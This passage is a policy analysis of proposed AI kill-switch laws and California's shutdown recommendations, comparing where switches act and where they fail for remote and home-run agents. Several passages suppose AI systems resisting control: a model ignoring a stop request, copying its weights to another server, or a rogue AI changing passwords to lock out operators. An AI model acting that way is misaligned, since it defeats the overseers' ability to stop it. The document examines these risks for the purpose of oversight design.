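The officials' report recommends that the state be able to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. It also recommends that companies develop verified procedures for shutting down their own models, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* adds that the state would use its power when a company refuses to contain a dangerous system. UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models* gives the conditions for such an order and the developer's right to challenge it. The main proposals compare as follows:

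| | AI Kill Switch Act | AI Emergency Button Act | California's recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can decide on a shutdown | The company or the Department of Homeland Security | The company | The company, or the state if the company refuses to act |
| What justifies a government order | An incident that has already occurred | No government order | Compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe or a serious risk of losing human control |
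| How the company can challenge an order | Ask the department, then petition a federal court | Not applicable | Go to court, which can temporarily suspend the order |
| Latest status | Introduced on 23 July, still a proposal in mid-November | Fast-track request blocked on 16 September | Not binding, and needs legislation |

California's legislators can introduce bills from 7 December. Newsom leaves office in January, so his successor, Xavier Becerra, may have to decide whether to sign one.

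### Where each switch acts

Feldgoise and colleagues compare AI kill switches to the emergency shutdown systems in refineries and chemical plants. They point out that a switch for AI could act at many levels, from the chips a model runs on to the networks its agents use. Whoever has technical control at a given level may not be the model's developer. Actions at each level can be narrow or broad. For example, an engineer can block one internet address or many, and disconnect a single chip or a whole data centre.

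Applied to the mail agent on the home computer, this approach shows how much depends on where the model runs:

| Where the switch acts | Who controls it | Agent with a remote model | Agent with a model on the owner's disk |
|---|---|---|---|
| The owner's account with the model provider | Model provider | Stops this agent's next decision | No effect |
| The whole model | Model provider | Stops the next decision of every agent that uses it | No effect |
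| Data centre power | Data centre operator | Same, but also stops unrelated services there | No effect |
| The home internet connection | Owner or internet company | Cuts off the model and the mailbox | Cuts off the mailbox, but not files on the computer |
| The mail account | Owner or mail host | Closes the mailbox to the agent | Closes the mailbox to the agent |
| The runtime | Owner | Stops the agent on this computer | Stops the agent on this computer |

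Lieu's bill, Kennedy's bill and the California recommendations mostly fall under the first two rows. Feldgoise and colleagues note that whoever orders a shutdown has to identify the source of the incident, the least disruptive way to halt it, who controls that mechanism and how to reach them. None of the three proposals would let the agent's owner order a shutdown.

### An agent that calls a remote model

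If the department orders the company behind the mail agent's model to stop inference at 3 pm, the agent can't choose another action after that, even if its model would have ignored a request to stop.

However, a script that the agent has already started on the owner's computer keeps deleting messages, and a reply that the agent has scheduled with the mail host still goes out. If the owner has set up another company's model as a fallback, the runtime can send the conversation to that model, and the agent continues with the same token and memory.

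The nightly schedule also remains in place, and the agent keeps its access to the mailbox. Once the department lifts the order, an agent with a task ledger can resume the deletions.

The model company may have no contact details for an owner who bought his agent from another company, so he may not know why the agent has stopped. He might respond to the error messages by connecting a different model, which would restart the job.

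### An agent that runs open weights at home

An open-weight model is one whose developer publishes its weights, so that anyone can download and run it. If the mail agent uses such a model, the developer can remove the weights from its website and shut down any copies it hosts, but the copy on the owner's disk still works.

The AI Kill Switch Act would hardly apply here. The man is exempt because he uses his copy privately. The developer would fall under the bill only if it also offered the model through an online service or a similar mechanism and earned $500 million from it. When revising the definitions, the department must consider how companies make their weights available, so it could try to include more open-weight developers, but they would still have no connection to his computer.

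The owner has more power over this agent than the developer or the government does, because he can delete the model himself. The other steps for stopping and removing the agent are the same as with a remote model.

A law could require software for open-weight models to include a remote off switch. But owners could remove it from any program whose code is public, and an attacker who took control of the switch could disable every agent that still had it.

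### Misuse of state power

A US government order has already led to two AI models being taken offline without a kill-switch law. On 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department used export controls to order Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals' access to its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic said the order followed a report that Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic suspended access for everyone because it couldn't reliably check users' nationality. The department lifted the controls later that month, according to Roll Call.

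The legal scholar Alan Rozenshtein argues that the episode showed the government has enormous power over advanced AI but no coherent legal framework for using it, according to Small Wars Journal's *America’s AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026). TechRound's *Should Governments Have The Power To Switch Off The World’s Most Powerful* reports that, in another case, a federal judge found that the Pentagon's attempt to blacklist Anthropic was probably unlawful retaliation for the company's speech. An administration that wanted to punish an AI company could misuse a shutdown order in the same way.

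Lieu replies that the government needs a "clear authority and process" for shutting down rogue models. This answers Rozenshtein's complaint well, because Lieu's bill requires consultation, proportionate action and a report to Congress. But the bill leaves export controls unchanged, so officials who disliked the new procedure could still use those instead. Its definition of a loss-of-control scenario is also loose enough to cover fairly ordinary mistakes. If a user tells an agent to suggest emails to delete and it empties her inbox, one could say it pursued a goal she didn't intend.

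Kennedy avoids this danger by leaving the switch with the companies. But a company loses money for every hour its model is off, which gives it a reason to wait. California's approach seems better than either, because the company acts first, the state must use the least restrictive measure that works, and a court can quickly suspend the order. Legislators would still have to define an "imminent" threat. In *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, Frazier and Klaassen (2026) call it dangerously unclear who would use these switches, what they would shut off and when this would be justified.

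### Disruption to services that depend on a model

Paul objected to Kennedy's bill because, he said, AI will be in search engines, medical programs and much else. He asked whether doctors would have to build a kill switch into software that analyses prescriptions. He proposed that a bipartisan committee study the risks first, but Kennedy rejected the proposal as another delay.

Lieu's thresholds would probably exempt the maker of a prescription program from building a switch, but the program would still stop if it depended on a model that the government had shut down. Anthropic's customers were in this position in June, although the order concerned only some of them.

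The bill provides for a graduated response and requires the department to consider the risk to critical infrastructure when it writes the rules. A backup helps a hospital only if somebody has built and tested it beforehand, and the bill doesn't clearly require anyone to do so. The hospital would also learn of an emergency order only after the department had issued it. In most cases, the department should therefore start with the account or capability causing the harm and shut down the whole model only if that fails.

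The Washington Examiner opinion article *An ‘AI kill switch’ won’t stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026) imagines a rogue AI that has changed the passwords on its servers and locked out the people trying to stop it. A switch that operators can reach only by logging in to those servers would then be useless. This is a reason to have a second switch at another level, such as the data centre's power supply, but it isn't a good reason to have none.

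### Copies that nobody can reach

TechRound objects that a model's dangerous capability may already be "out in the wild" when a government orders a shutdown. This is true of open-weight models, and would be true of a model that had copied its weights to someone else's server. The AI Kill Switch Act treats a model's unauthorised access to its weights as an example of loss of control, but none of the four capabilities it requires would stop a copy that is running elsewhere. Feldgoise and colleagues expect that stopping an escaped agent may require using several broad switches at once, and more coordination between the people who control them.

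Supporters of the bill make a more modest claim. Brendan Steinhauser, who heads the Alliance for Secure AI, told Roll Call that no law guarantees that companies can shut down their most powerful models when something goes wrong. A switch that works only on a company's own servers is still useful, because many agents rely on models running there to make their decisions. If the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face were calling models on OpenAI's servers, the company could have halted the attack by stopping inference, provided that someone at OpenAI had noticed it.

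Detection may therefore matter as much as the switch. The bill gives companies 15 days to report an incident, as California does now for critical safety incidents. California's advisers recommend cutting this to 48 hours, which is much better but still slow for an attack under way.

### Why users get neither removal nor rollback

All four capabilities in the AI Kill Switch Act affect only the model or access to it. They do not delete an agent's runtime, memory or schedules from a user's computer, or cancel its token for a mail account. The Stop Rogue AI Act does address an organisation's power to revoke an agent's access, but a model developer usually has no control over accounts at other companies.

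Shutting down the model can make rollback harder. If an agent is moving 3,000 messages between accounts and stops after deleting 1,000 that it hasn't yet copied, the owner has to find the missing ones without the agent's help. A runtime that has saved a list of compensating actions can carry them out without a model, but an "undo agent" that uses the same model would stop too.

The model's telemetry might help a user work out what the agent did. The company has to preserve it after an emergency order, but the bill doesn't entitle users to a copy. It also exempts nonpublic information that companies submit to the department from freedom of information laws. Victims of an agent's actions have to seek repair elsewhere. In November, California's attorney general sued OpenAI to hold it legally responsible for cyberattacks by its agents, according to CalMatters.

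Covered companies would already have to be able to suspend a single account, but only they and the department could decide that it posed a risk. The bill could also let account holders suspend their own accounts, which would be useful and require little extra work. They could do this through a page that works from a phone and doesn't depend on the agent. The page could then list the tokens to revoke and any other steps that the model company can't take for them.

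### Senator Warner's draft on changing agents

Senator Mark Warner's draft AI AGENT Act is about users' power to choose and replace agents. Users could change agents freely without losing access to certain online platforms, according to *AI AGENT Act*, a one-page summary from Warner's office. Agents would owe their users a duty of loyalty, and companies could use users' data commercially only where strictly necessary. Certain large platforms would have to give agents secure access, and the Federal Trade Commission would keep a registry of trusted agents.

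The draft mainly aims to promote competition, much like the EU's rule on uninstalling built-in apps. Warner wants start-ups to compete with the largest technology companies, which they can't do if users have to give up their shopping or travel accounts to try a new agent.

A user who changes agents also needs the old one to stop. If she moves her shopping from one agent to another and the first still has a working token, both can place orders. The summary doesn't mention cancelling the old agent's access or deleting its memory. An explicit rule would be easier to enforce than the argument that an agent breaks its duty of loyalty if it keeps using an account after its user has replaced it. The rule would require the company behind the old agent to cancel its tokens, delete its memory after offering her a copy, and confirm both steps to her.

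The registry could also serve as a narrower kill switch. According to the summary, the regulator should be able to "quickly curtail products that violate consumers' trust". If platforms then refused to admit an agent the regulator had curtailed, it would lose access to users' accounts whether its model ran remotely or on a home computer. Other agents using the same model could keep working. Users would still need refunds for anything the agent had already bought.
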